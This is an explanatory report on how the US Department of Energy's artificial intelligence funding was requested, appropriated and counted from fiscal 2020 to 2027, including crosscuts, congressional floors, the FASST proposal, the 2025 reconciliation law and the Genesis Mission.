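# US Department of Energy Budget Requests and Appropriations for Artificial Intelligence, Fiscal Years 2020 to 2027

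## How the Department of Energy's AI money is requested, approved and counted

The US Department of Energy (DOE) oversees 17 national laboratories, maintains the country's nuclear weapons and funds a large share of American research in physics, chemistry and energy technology. Part of its money goes to artificial intelligence (AI): supercomputers, research on new methods, and AI tools for nuclear security and the power grid. Through fiscal 2026, Congress never put this money in one account, but included it in larger sums for other purposes. Totals for DOE's AI budget in the same year therefore differ, though most are correct under their own definitions of AI spending.

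A fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year it ends in, so FY2026 began on 1 October 2025.

### From request to spending

AI funding usually starts with the President's annual budget request to Congress, which provides no money by itself. DOE supports the request with congressional justifications, which explain what it is requesting for each program and why. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees then each write an Energy and Water bill, which funds DOE, federal water projects and some small agencies for the year. DOE receives roughly 80 percent of the bill's funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's history of these bills, *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026). In a report accompanying each bill, the committee divides the bill's accounts among programs and gives DOE directions.

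The House and Senate must agree on one text. E&E News' *House Energy-Water bill backs nuclear and AI, cuts renewables* described the House's FY2027 bill as the Republicans' opening proposal, because the final version needs votes from both parties to pass the Senate. Negotiators publish an explanatory statement with the agreed text, which replaces the two committee reports as the main guide to how the money is divided. The bill's amounts count as "enacted" only after both chambers have passed it and the President has signed it.

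The FY2026 bill took most of a year. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration sent its first request on 2 May 2025, and the House committee approved a bill on 17 July. According to fedbudgetguy's timeline in *Energy and Water Development, and Related Agencies*, Senate Republicans released a draft on 24 November without Democratic agreement, and negotiators published a common text on 5 January 2026. The President signed the law on 23 January, sixteen weeks after the fiscal year began.

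The explanatory statement matters because the law gives so little detail. For the Office of Science, DOE's basic research arm, the FY2026 law appropriates $8.25 billion for "science activities" and reserves $226.8 million for program direction, which is mostly federal staff. It does not mention AI. The statement divides the money among programs, and Section 4 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–74* (2026) gives it the same effect on the allocation of funds as a formal conference committee's statement.

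House appropriators wrote a stricter version into their bill for the following year. Section 301 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9022* (2026) requires DOE to spend the amounts in the committee report's table. DOE needs prior approval from both Appropriations Committees to raise or lower any program's funding by more than $5 million or 10 percent, whichever is less. For a billion-dollar program, the limit is about half of one percent. DOE also may not use such a shift to create or end a program.

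After that, the department spends the money, mainly through its laboratories and awards to universities and companies. Most Office of Science money stays available until it is spent, so an enacted amount is a poor guide to what DOE spent in a given year.

When Congress has no bill ready by 1 October, it normally passes a continuing resolution (CR), a stopgap law that funds agencies, usually at the previous year's rate. In FY2025 the stopgap lasted the whole year. The March 2025 law funded most programs in the bill at their FY2024 level, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *What Does the Reconciliation Bill Mean for the Department of Energy?* Funding for individual programs could still change sharply. Wind, solar and hydrogen research fell from $625 million in FY2024 to $108 million in DOE's FY2025 spending plan, according to Holt and Normand's *Energy and Water Development* (2025).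 Program figures for that year can therefore reflect the department's choices more than Congress's, even where DOE's tables label them "enacted".

Some money reaches DOE outside this cycle. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 (IIJA) gave the department about $53 billion for FY2022 to FY2025, and later budgets have drawn on the unspent part for other purposes. DOE also receives money through reconciliation, a special budget procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority. The reconciliation law of July 2025 gave DOE about $5.3 billion, some of it for AI. The Congressional Research Service excludes both kinds of money from its table of regular appropriations, and many other published totals also leave them out.

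### The accounts that hold AI money

Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR), the Office of Science program that people most often mistake for DOE's AI budget, received $1.116 billion in FY2026. DOE counted $117.0 million of that, a little over a tenth, as AI funding. Adding the $110.5 million that DOE counted separately for quantum work brings the combined share to about a fifth at most. The program's chapter in the department's FY2027 request, *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, also covers applied mathematics, computer science, scientific software, and the supercomputers and networks that researchers in every field use.

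More than two thirds of the Office of Science's AI money goes to programs outside ASCR: materials and chemistry, biology, fusion, particle physics, nuclear physics and isotopes. High Energy Physics, the particle physics program, had $80.9 million of it in FY2026. Its researchers use AI to sort enormous amounts of detector data and to tune particle beams.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the semiautonomous part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, nonproliferation and naval reactors. Its Advanced Simulation and Computing program pays for the supercomputers and codes that weapons scientists use to assess warheads without explosive tests. The program is part of the Weapons Activities account, which received $20.38 billion in FY2026. DOE counts $219.8 million of that account, about 1 percent, as AI, but does not break out the simulation program's share. It counts another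 $51.5 million as AI in NNSA's nonproliferation account, where the work includes models for detecting signs of foreign weapons programs and a framework for judging how far AI could advance an adversary's nuclear capability.

DOE's applied energy offices, which develop technologies such as reactors, grid equipment and critical minerals, have smaller sums for AI, spread across dozens of budget lines. For example, the nuclear energy office supports a project that would use AI to design, license, build and operate a reactor.

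The table adds up the entries in DOE's AI count by type of office, in millions of dollars.

| Where the money sits | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ASCR | 89.9 | 117.0 | 119.5 |
| Other Office of Science programs | 184.1 | 255.8 | 250.9 |
| NNSA | 175.6 | 282.6 | 224.7 |
| Applied energy offices | 194.9 | 222.1 | 154.7 |
| ARPA-E (high-risk energy research) | 117.5 | to be determined | to be determined |
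| Office of AI and Quantum (proposed funding) | – | – | 1,200.0 |
| Administrative and other offices | 7.0 | 11.5 | 19.2 |
| **Total** | **769.0** | **888.9** | **1,969.0** |

### Floors and ceilings

Congress does not vote on most of these entries. The table it uses to control Office of Science funding has a single line for ASCR. To direct AI funding within that line, appropriators specify in the report or statement that AI should receive "not less than" some amount (a floor) or "up to" some amount (a ceiling).

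Neither a floor nor a ceiling adds money to the account. H.R. 9022, for example, gives the office of the Army's assistant secretary for civil works $7 million, of which "not less than" $1 million must pay for liaison with Congress. The office gets $7 million with or without that clause. Similarly, a floor of $100 million for AI within ASCR would leave ASCR's total unchanged. The program would have to move money from mathematics, networks or something else only if it had planned to spend less than $100 million on AI. Since ASCR already counted $117.0 million as AI in FY2026, such a floor might have changed nothing. A ceiling is even weaker evidence of AI spending, because a program can comply with "up to $100 million" by spending very little.

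News reports and press releases often present a floor as new funding. Adding it to the program's total counts the same dollars twice.

### What DOE counts as AI

The figures in the table come from a crosscut, a presentation in which DOE gathers spending on one subject from many accounts. A crosscut does not appropriate money. DOE's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists, by office and budget line, the amounts that staff regard as AI or machine learning. According to a footnote, the count includes "programmatic funding to develop and improve AI/ML technology" and the administrative cost of DOE's "procurement and use of commercial AI tools". It would therefore include both the development of a new algorithm for fusion reactors and a chatbot subscription for headquarters.

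This is a broad definition, and DOE does not seem to apply it evenly. The National Energy Technology Laboratory, which works mostly on fossil fuels, leases a supercomputer called Joule 3 for $6 million a year. More than half of the laboratory's research projects depend on high-performance computing, so the machine is for general use, but the crosscut includes the lease. It evidently leaves out the running costs of ASCR's far larger supercomputers. The department describes ASCR's AI entry as research, software and industry partnerships, and the entry is much too small to cover those costs too. The crosscut also includes a secure grid communications program that DOE says serves purposes unrelated to AI as well. The $1.2 billion requested for the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum (AIQ) appears in full in the AI crosscut and not at all in the quantum one.

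The totals are also not fully comparable from year to year. ARPA-E chooses its projects during the year, so DOE had no FY2026 figure for it and left it out of that year's total. The table shows AI money growing by 16 percent from FY2025 to FY2026, but the increase is 36 percent if ARPA-E is excluded from both years. The crosscut also has no row for the AI money in the 2025 reconciliation law, although DOE mentions that law in the accompanying text.

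A crosscut may not match a committee report because appropriators write an AI amount in advance, usually as a direction to one program, while DOE's offices classify their own work afterwards, under a definition that also covers office software. Congress never enacted the $888.9 million in the "FY 2026 Enacted" column as an AI total. The crosscut is probably the best guide to how AI money is spread across the department, but the statement and its tables are a better guide to what Congress decided.

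An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, and federal documents since then often do. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the legal definition stayed the same.

### One bill, two increases

Two documents can agree on the size of an appropriation but report different increases. H.R. 9022 would give the Office of Science $8.525 billion in FY2027. The House Appropriations Committee's May summary, *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), reports this as $125 million above the FY2026 "program level". The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, a briefing paper for a hearing on 10 June, reports an increase of $275 million.

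Working backwards gives a starting figure of $8.4 billion for the appropriators and $8.25 billion for the Science Committee. The $8.25 billion is the appropriation in the FY2026 law. The $8.4 billion matches the "total resources" for science in the House Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*. The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* notes that the $8.25 billion excludes supplementary money from the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act (IIJA). So in FY2026 the Office of Science had $8.25 billion in new money and $150 million transferred from the IIJA.

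The House's FY2027 bill has no such supplement for the Office of Science. Section 313 moves $2.675 billion of IIJA money to nuclear energy and $100 million to loan guarantees for reactors. Congress would appropriate $275 million more in new money for science, but the laboratories would therefore have only $125 million more to spend. The smaller figure is the better measure of how much research the budget can support.

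The $150 million apparently went to Basic Energy Sciences, the materials and chemistry program, and not to ASCR. Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), which reproduces the hearing paper, puts that program's FY2026 level at $2.68 billion, compared with $2.53 billion in DOE's table. Using the higher figure in DOE's table brings the Office of Science total to $8.4 billion. The Science Committee's staff thus used different FY2026 bases for the Office of Science and for Basic Energy Sciences, its largest program.

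For the department as a whole, the choice of base turns a rise into a cut:

| | FY2027 House bill | Change from FY2026 appropriation | Change from FY2026 program level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office of Science | $8.525 billion | +$275 million | +$125 million |
| All of DOE | $50.359 billion | +$1,235 million | −$456 million |

The two bases for all of DOE differ by about $1.7 billion. This is consistent with a finding by the American Public Power Association, a utility group, that Congress covered $1.7 billion of FY2026 funding by reusing earlier appropriations.

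The size of the request also depends on whether this old money is counted. On 12 May the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) put DOE's FY2027 request at $59.330 billion, and the 23 June update put it at $54.522 billion. The figure fell because the House committee's calculation left out $4.7 billion that the administration had proposed to transfer from the IIJA to pay for some items. The administration had not cut its request. The transfers included the $1.2 billion for AIQ, so the committee's figure omits more than 60 percent of the AI money in DOE's FY2027 crosscut.

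## Fiscal 2020 to 2025: from small research lines to the FASST proposal

The administration's FY2020 budget requested $71 million for AI and machine learning in the Office of Science, equal to about 1 percent of the $7.0 billion Congress gave the office that year. The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the President's request, listed the AI money beside $169 million for quantum information science and $500 million for exascale computing, DOE's effort to build supercomputers that can do a billion billion calculations per second. By FY2023 the AI figure had more than doubled to $165.9 million, or about 2 percent of the office's budget.

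The amounts below are in millions of dollars. Most of the AI amounts come from lists of "research initiatives" in the overviews of DOE's science requests. Like the later crosscut, these lists are tallies, not appropriations. A blank cell means that these documents do not give the amount, not that it is zero.

| Fiscal year | AI request, Office of Science | AI floor | AI funding, as DOE counted it | ASCR request | ASCR enacted |
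|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020 | 71 | | 71 | | 980.0 |
| 2021 | 125 | 100 | 124.4 | 988.1 | 1,015.0 |
| 2022 | 129 | 120 | 129.8 | | |
| 2023 | 169.0 | | 165.9 | 1,068.7 | 1,068.0 |
| 2024 | 167.0 | | | 1,126.0 | |
| 2025 | | no new floor | 274.0 (crosscut) | 1,152.7 | |

### Requests and floors

The largest proportional increase came in the FY2021 request. The administration proposed cutting the Office of Science by 16.6 percent, to $5.84 billion, while raising its AI funding by 76 percent. The Office of Management and Budget and FYI, the science policy news service of the American Institute of Physics, put the AI request at $125 million. All six of the office's research programs would contribute, including Nuclear Physics for the first time. Nuclear Physics would use AI in its research and to run its accelerators, according to the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2021 Congressional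 Budget Justification*.

*Department of Energy FY 2021 R&D Budget Request*, a summary by the mechanical engineers' society ASME, gives a larger figure for the same request, more than $200 million for AI across the whole department. Subtracting the $125 million leaves at least $75 million for NNSA, the applied energy offices and the rest of the department, but ASME did not break down that remainder. DOE's lists of science initiatives leave out NNSA, so they give no AI request for the department's nuclear weapons agency in any of these years. DOE's later crosscut shows $175.6 million for NNSA in FY2025, but this is the funding the agency had rather than the amount it requested.

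Congress rejected the proposed FY2021 cut and gave the Office of Science $7.03 billion, directing it to spend at least $100 million on AI. The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* (2022) lists $124.4 million in AI funding for FY2021, almost exactly the amount originally requested.

The next year, the administration asked for about $129 million. The American Institute of Physics reported that House appropriators proposed a floor of $115 million and Senate appropriators proposed $120 million. The final agreement used the Senate's number, and DOE counted $129.8 million in AI funding that year. In both years the floor was below what DOE already planned to spend, so it probably did little to increase AI funding, but it limited how far DOE could move money out of AI if its priorities changed. The floor for quantum research was about twice as high, at $245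 million in FY2022.

DOE asked for another large increase in FY2023, to $169.0 million, and counted $165.9 million for that year. Congress gave ASCR within a million dollars of its request. Some of the AI money was for work outside computer science. The biology and environment program planned to develop AI software that would make climate models more accurate and run on future DOE machines. In fusion, researchers used data from 15,000 plasma discharges at the DIII-D facility in San Diego to build a model of how the plasma behaves. They then used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions, to train a controller that adjusts the machine's heating and the plasma's rotation in real time.

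After that, the AI requests stopped growing. For FY2024 the administration asked for $167.0 million for AI, $2.0 million less than its FY2023 request and $1.1 million more than DOE's count for FY2023. According to the Department of Energy's *Science FY 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* (2023), the large increases were for fusion ($276 million for a new initiative), clean energy research ($75 million more) and microelectronics ($62 million more). The administration requested $8.80 billion for the whole Office of Science, and Congress provided $8.24 billion.

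The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024) lists $1,033.1 million for ASCR in FY2024. This is the annual rate under temporary stopgap funding rather than the final appropriation, so it does not establish a cut from FY2023. President Biden signed the FY2024 appropriations on 9 March 2024, two days before he sent Congress the FY2025 request, evidently too late for DOE to update its tables.

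### A coordinating office without research money

In September 2019 DOE set up an Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) to coordinate AI work across the department. The office had no appropriation of its own at first, and its line in DOE's FY2021 budget tables shows zeros for FY2019 and FY2020 (Department of Energy, 2020). The administration then requested $5 million for it, a small sum compared with the $200 million or more of AI work it was supposed to coordinate.

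AITO later lost its separate budget line. In its FY2024 request, DOE proposed moving the office into the Office of Science, where it would remain the "principal organizer" of AI activities that cut across programs. The House Appropriations Committee's FY2025 report listed no AITO account between Science and nuclear waste disposal.

An office of this size could write strategies and look for gaps, but it could not pay to fill them. The research programs controlled that money, and each had its own priorities and scientists to support. This is partly why DOE's AI spending in these years was the sum of many small decisions, and it helps explain the appeal of the single large program that DOE proposed in 2024.

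### Where the exascale money went

Exascale computing was a much bigger item than AI at the start of the period. DOE spent the money on two machines, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and on the Exascale Computing Project, which wrote software and scientific applications for them. The project met its performance targets in 2023, and DOE closed it out in FY2024, ahead of schedule and under budget. Funding for the whole exascale effort in the Office of Science fell quickly:

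| | FY2021 | FY2022 | FY2023 | FY2024 request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exascale computing ($ millions) | 479.9 | 445.0 | 268.0 | 14.0 |
| AI and machine learning ($ millions) | 124.4 | 129.8 | 165.9 | 167.0 |

ASCR's budget did not fall as the exascale work ended. For FY2023, DOE had requested $227.0 million for exascale within ASCR, including $150.0 million for the computing center at Argonne. If Congress provided that amount, ASCR had about $841 million for everything else that year. The FY2024 request would have raised this to $1,112 million. Most of that $271 million increase would have come from money freed by the end of the exascale work, and only $58 million from growth in ASCR's total budget.

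DOE planned to spend little of this money on anything it labeled AI, since its FY2024 request for AI across the Office of Science was only $1.1 million above the FY2023 level. DOE wanted ASCR to run Frontier and Aurora, plan upgrades to its computing centers, and expand basic research in mathematics and computer science as work moved over from the exascale project. It also wanted to fund new microelectronics centers and clean energy research.

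The AI label is too narrow to capture all of DOE's investment in AI, though. Exascale machines can train AI models as well as run simulations, and DOE designed the exascale project's software for both. The project also paid for AI work directly. It worked with the National Cancer Institute to develop CANDLE, an AI code for cancer research that scientists have since used to look for COVID-19 treatments. Any estimate of how much DOE had invested in its AI capacity by 2023 would have to include some of the exascale money, but there is no obvious way to decide how much.

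Congress also funded ASCR outside the annual appropriations bills. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave the program $163.8 million to reduce what it owed on leased supercomputers, which eased its later budgets. Oak Ridge used $57.0 million toward buying Frontier outright, Argonne put $54.1 million into a larger down payment on Aurora, and the computing center at Berkeley used $52.7 million for Perlmutter. DOE said the aim was to avoid high interest payments, which would have come out of ASCR's regular appropriations.

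### FASST

In 2024 DOE proposed a much larger program, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). It would have four parts: preparing the laboratories' scientific data for use in AI, building computers, developing AI models, and applying the models to research, energy and national security.

The case for it rested partly on competition with other countries. At a Senate hearing on the FY2025 budget, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said that quantum computing, AI and fusion all needed funding "because we are facing global competition", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. She said the United States was first and was not going to lose that position. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who then chaired the Senate's energy committee, also argued that the country had to act before its adversaries did.

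This argument supports federal spending on AI but does not explain why DOE should do the spending. The better argument for DOE is that its laboratories already had large scientific datasets, many of them classified, which a commercial AI company could not simply obtain. They also had some of the world's fastest computers and staff who had spent years adapting scientific software to them. The weakness in this argument is that DOE had little experience building the largest general-purpose AI models, and companies were already spending far more on them than the department's whole AI budget.

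Manchin and Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced the Department of Energy AI Act on 10 July 2024. The bill would have expanded AI computing across the 17 national laboratories, with a focus on using the most advanced AI models to help researchers work with their data. Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* (2024) identified FASST as one of the bill's main components. The bill would also have authorized an Office of Critical and Emerging Technology, according to Axios (2024), and required a strategy for using AI in the energy sector. It would also have required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write rules on using advanced technology to shorten the waiting lists for connecting power plants to the grid.

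Even if it had passed, the bill would not have given DOE any money for FASST. An authorization law sets up a program or permits an agency to run one, and it often names the amounts that Congress may later provide. The money has to come from an appropriations law, which can provide less than the authorized amount or nothing. For example, the Energy and Water bill also funds the Army Corps of Engineers, but many of the Corps's authorized projects have gone without federal funding for years, according to the Congressional Research Service.

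Appropriators could also have funded much of FASST without waiting for Manchin and Murkowski's bill, because DOE already ran AI research under older laws, from the 1977 act that created the department to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. An appropriation would have let the laboratories start work, while an authorization would have made the program harder for a later administration to drop and given its supporters a funding target to cite each year.

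### The FY2025 bills

President Biden had sent his FY2025 request to Congress on 11 March 2024, before the FASST bill. DOE's overview of the science request listed AI among the priorities that would receive more money. But the overview did not mention FASST, and it left out the list of initiatives where DOE had reported the AI amount in the two previous years. Granholm told senators that the budget had $1.9 billion for "critical and emerging technologies", but that sum also covered biotechnology and quantum research, so it does not show how much was requested for AI.

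The totals for the Office of Science are easier to compare:

| Stage | Office of Science, FY2025 | Change from FY2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| President's request | $8.583 billion | +$343 million |
| House committee | $8.390 billion | +$150 million |
| Senate committee | $8.600 billion | +$360 million |
| Full-year law | $8.240 billion | none |

The House committee approved its bill on 9 July 2024. The bill would have given the Office of Science less than the administration requested (AGU 2024), but ASCR fared better than most of the office's programs. The Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update* called ASCR's increase "healthy".

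The House Appropriations Committee (2024) supported the department's own use of AI but offered no money for it. It commended DOE's strategy for adopting AI and encouraged the department to consider a private system for running large language models without losing control of its data. Its instructions for NNSA's supercomputing program concerned computer memory and did not set an amount for AI. The committee showed more interest in AI for guarding nuclear sites. NNSA had run a pilot program that used commercial technology to detect intruders on the ground and in the air, and the committee wanted a briefing on the results and on the cost of wider use.

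The Senate committee went further and supported FASST by name in its report, which Senator Patty Murray filed on 1 August with the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024). According to the Computing Research Association (2024), which represents computer science departments and research laboratories, the report recommended a new line item of $100 million for AI and machine learning and, separately, a floor of $160 million for AI across the Office of Science, with ASCR in a leading role.

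How generous this was depends on whether the two amounts overlap. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for the Office of Science, added them together and thanked the Senate for $260 million, which would have been over 50 percent more than the $167.0 million requested for AI in FY2024. But if the $100 million counted toward the floor, DOE could have complied by spending $160 million on AI, less than the $165.9 million it had counted for FY2023. A new line item would still have mattered, because it would have reserved money for AI in a way that a floor spread over several programs does not. The $100 million would have been a small start toward FASST's goals.

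### The full-year stopgap

Neither bill became law. On 15 March 2025, almost halfway through the fiscal year, President Trump signed the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act (P.L. 119-4), which kept the Office of Science at its FY2024 level of $8.24 billion.

The lack of instructions mattered as much for AI as the flat total. The law set amounts for whole accounts but generally not for the programs inside them, and Congress published no explanatory statement with it, as the Congressional Research Service noted. The Senate's $100 million line and $160 million floor appeared only in a committee report on a bill that had failed, and they did not bind DOE. The department could largely decide for itself how much of its science budget to spend on AI.

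DOE's later crosscut suggests that it used a good deal. The entries for ASCR and the other science programs total $274.0 million for FY2025, which is 64 percent more than the FY2024 request and slightly more than the Senate's two recommendations combined. Some of the difference may be real growth, because program managers had good reasons to move toward AI in 2025 with or without instructions from Congress. But the crosscut also includes items such as the administrative cost of commercial AI tools, which DOE may not have counted in its earlier lists of research initiatives. The two series have no year in common, so comparing them can't show how much of the increase comes from the change in method.

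The Manchin–Murkowski bill to authorize FASST expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and the full-year appropriations law for fiscal 2025 contained no money for the program. In November 2025, the Genesis Mission revived the idea of a single DOE program that would combine the laboratories' data, computers and models. Four months earlier, a reconciliation law had given the department AI money outside the annual appropriations bills.

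## The 2025 reconciliation law, the fiscal 2026 budget and the start of the Genesis Mission

President Trump signed the reconciliation law, P.L. 119-21, on 4 July 2025. It is commonly known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but DOE calls it the Working Families Tax Cut in its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* and its announcements of AI awards. The law gave DOE $150 million for AI in civilian science and $115 million for AI at NNSA, together about 5 percent of the department's money from the law.

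Section 50404 covers the civilian money. AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives its text in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025). The Secretary of Energy must have the national laboratories work with American industry to prepare DOE's scientific data for AI, so that it is "structured, cleaned, and preprocessed", and must "initiate seed efforts for self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering". DOE must offer the models to researchers through an "American science cloud", a system of government, academic and private cloud computing. Others may use the data to design better microelectronics. DOE had until 30 September 2026 to commit the money, less than fifteen months after the law was enacted.

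A single line of the law gave the NNSA $115 million "for accelerating nuclear national security missions through artificial intelligence", according to the text in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025). The agency can commit the money until 30 September 2029.

The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), which DOE wrote before the law passed, assumed that reconciliation would give NNSA $1 billion for AI in nuclear security, with $146 million in FY2026 and $854 million in later years. Congress provided about a ninth of that. It also gave NNSA less overall, $3.885 billion instead of the assumed $6.0 billion, but AI lost a larger share of its assumed funding than any other item on NNSA's list. Some items received more than NNSA had assumed, including the warhead for a new sea-launched cruise missile, which got $400 million instead of $272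 million.

### The fiscal 2026 request

The administration requested $7.092 billion for the Office of Science in FY2026, a cut of $1.148 billion, or 14 percent. But the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget Request Overview* lists AI first among the priorities that would receive more money, ahead of quantum research, fusion and critical minerals. The overview gives no dollar amount for AI, so readers cannot check the promised increase against DOE's earlier figures.

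The program totals, in millions of dollars, give some idea of what the promise was worth:

| Office of Science program | FY2025 | FY2026 request | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ASCR | 1,036.2 | 1,016.0 | −2.0% |
| Isotopes | 169.6 | 162.3 | −4.3% |
| Fusion | 790.0 | 744.8 | −5.7% |
| Nuclear Physics | 825.6 | 767.9 | −7.0% |
| High Energy Physics | 1,224.6 | 1,112.8 | −9.1% |
| Basic Energy Sciences | 2,588.3 | 2,241.0 | −13.4% |
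| Biology and environment | 870.0 | 394.9 | −54.6% |
| **Whole office, including other lines** | **8,240.0** | **7,092.0** | **−13.9%** |

ASCR had the smallest cut of the seven programs. The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2025) shows no cut for ASCR because it compares the request with FY2024, when ASCR also received $1,016.0 million, $52 million less than in FY2023. The other programs fund most of the office's AI work, so protecting ASCR would not have protected most of that work. To increase AI spending, those programs would have had to cut their other work by more than the table shows.

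The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Advanced Scientific Computing Research Budget Request* proposed an increase of $18.6 million for supercomputers and networks and a cut of $38.8 million, or 12.5 percent, to research in mathematics and computing. DOE still said that the request "significantly increased" AI research. It planned to combine several efforts in applied mathematics and computer science and focus them on systems that join AI, quantum and conventional supercomputing. Partnerships that pair computer scientists with researchers in other fields would have been cut by 38 percent, to $35.2 million, though part of that cut was a transfer of research on AI memory to another line in the same budget. Among the research lines, only the one for new computing technologies would have grown, by $7.5 million, partly because of AI hardware.

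Some of the language came from the previous administration. DOE listed among ASCR's priorities "extended frontiers in AI for science, security, energy innovation, and technology", a phrase close to the full name of FASST. The request also included $2 million for an account called Critical and Emerging Technologies, a name similar to that of the office the FASST bill would have authorized.

For NNSA, the administration requested $30.0 billion, an increase of about 25 percent. This included $4.8 billion that it expected from reconciliation, and without that money the increase was less than 5 percent. The $146 million for AI in FY2026 was part of that $4.8 billion, so the administration never requested it from appropriators. NNSA also requested money in its nonproliferation account to study whether advanced AI models could help others obtain sensitive nuclear weapons information. The research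 and engineering line that contains NNSA's supercomputing program would have grown by 32 percent to $4.2 billion, but that line also covers fusion experiments and weapons engineering, and the figure may include some reconciliation money.

### The fiscal 2026 bills and law

Neither chamber accepted the proposed cuts. The administration requested $46.8 billion for the whole department, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House passed a bill on 4 September 2025 that included $48.5 billion, and the bill that Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana introduced on 1 December included $49.6 billion. In a December statement to the negotiators, the Energy Sciences Coalition (2025) thanked both chambers for rejecting the steep cuts to the Office of Science and said that their bills would keep its programs broadly stable.

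The final text combined the Energy and Water bill with two others. Representative Tom Cole of Oklahoma, chair of the House Appropriations Committee, brought it to the House floor on 8 January 2026 (Congressional Record, *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*, 2026). The President signed it on 23 January as P.L. 119-74.

Both Appropriations Committees reported $8.4 billion for the Office of Science, $160 million more than in FY2025. The Senate committee called all of this "new directed funding", and the House committee called it "total resources". The House's term is more accurate, because the law's $8.25 billion appropriation was only $10 million above FY2025 and the rest of the increase was the transferred IIJA money. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, criticized such transfers across the department and argued that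 Congress should have canceled the old funding and saved the money.

DOE's *FY 2027 Request Narrative SC Overview* implies a third figure for the Office of Science's FY2026 funding, $8.240 billion, because it lists the FY2027 request as $1,101.2 million below the FY2026 enacted level. That figure matches the FY2025 amount, so DOE may not have updated the comparison.

ASCR did better than the office as a whole. Its budget rose 7.7 percent, from $1,036.2 million to $1,116.3 million, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative Funding by Congressional Control*. The new total was $100 million above the administration's request. New money for the whole office grew by only $10 million, so the other programs together received about $70 million less. Most of that reduction was in the research line of Basic Energy Sciences, which fell by $59 million. The transferred infrastructure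 money, which apparently went to that program, more than made up for the reduction, so in effect ASCR could grow without a real cut to materials and chemistry research.

Congress did not designate ASCR's extra $80 million for AI. In its summary of the law, the House committee said the agreement maintained support for AI, supercomputing and quantum computing, without giving an amount for any of them. DOE's later crosscut shows ASCR's AI funding rising by $27.1 million, about a third of the program's increase. It also shows AI funding across the Office of Science rising from $274.0 million to $372.8 million. Some of that growth may come from programs describing more of their research as AI.

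Congress also restricted NNSA's AI work through the annual defense policy law. A section on the "appropriate scoping" of the agency's AI research, summarized in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, limits the use of NNSA's funds for that research. Other organizations may use NNSA's resources for a lasting national security AI program only if they pay the full cost and do not interfere with nuclear security work. The rest of DOE may still set up such programs with its own money, but the section makes it harder for the department to use NNSA's laboratories and computers in a wider AI program without paying for them.

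### An executive order without an appropriation

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put DOE in charge of it. DOE plans to build a combined research system, which it calls the American Science and Security Platform.

The order provided no money, because under the Constitution only Congress can appropriate it. A president can set a department's priorities for the money it already has, within the purposes Congress chose. When President Trump signed the order, DOE did not yet have a budget for the year, and a stopgap law was funding it at the FY2025 rate until 30 January 2026. Money for a quick start could therefore come only from the stopgap funding, unspent funds from earlier years, and the AI money in the reconciliation law.

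### The first awards

DOE announced the first large awards, worth over $320 million, in December 2025. *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* says the money came from the Working Families Tax Cut "and other DOE appropriations". Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, credited the tax law by name and said the American Science Cloud and the Transformational AI Model Consortium, two of the investments, were creating the program's foundation.

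Both projects came from Section 50404. The cloud has the name used in the law, and the section's title is "Transformational artificial intelligence models". DOE had also issued a request for information about a public-private consortium that would prepare DOE's data and build self-improving models. The notice, which the University of Wisconsin newsletter eCALS reprinted in *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models*, cites Section 50404 as the basis for the plan. The first part of the Genesis Mission was therefore largely work that Congress had required and funded four months before the President's order.

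However, the law can account for less than half of the money. Even if DOE used the full $150 million from Section 50404, at least $170 million had to come from elsewhere. Most of that probably did not come from NNSA's $115 million, because Congress provided that money for nuclear security missions. The rest probably came from the regular budgets of DOE's research programs. Gil's statement could suggest that the reconciliation law paid for nearly everything.

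In March 2026 DOE opened a $293 million call for proposals to use new AI models on a list of national science and technology challenges. According to Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, a listing on a grants website, six DOE offices issued the call: the Office of Science and the offices for critical minerals, nuclear cleanup, nuclear energy, electricity, and oil, gas and geothermal energy. Awards range from $500,000 to $5 million, and the listing gives a deadline of 17 December 2026.

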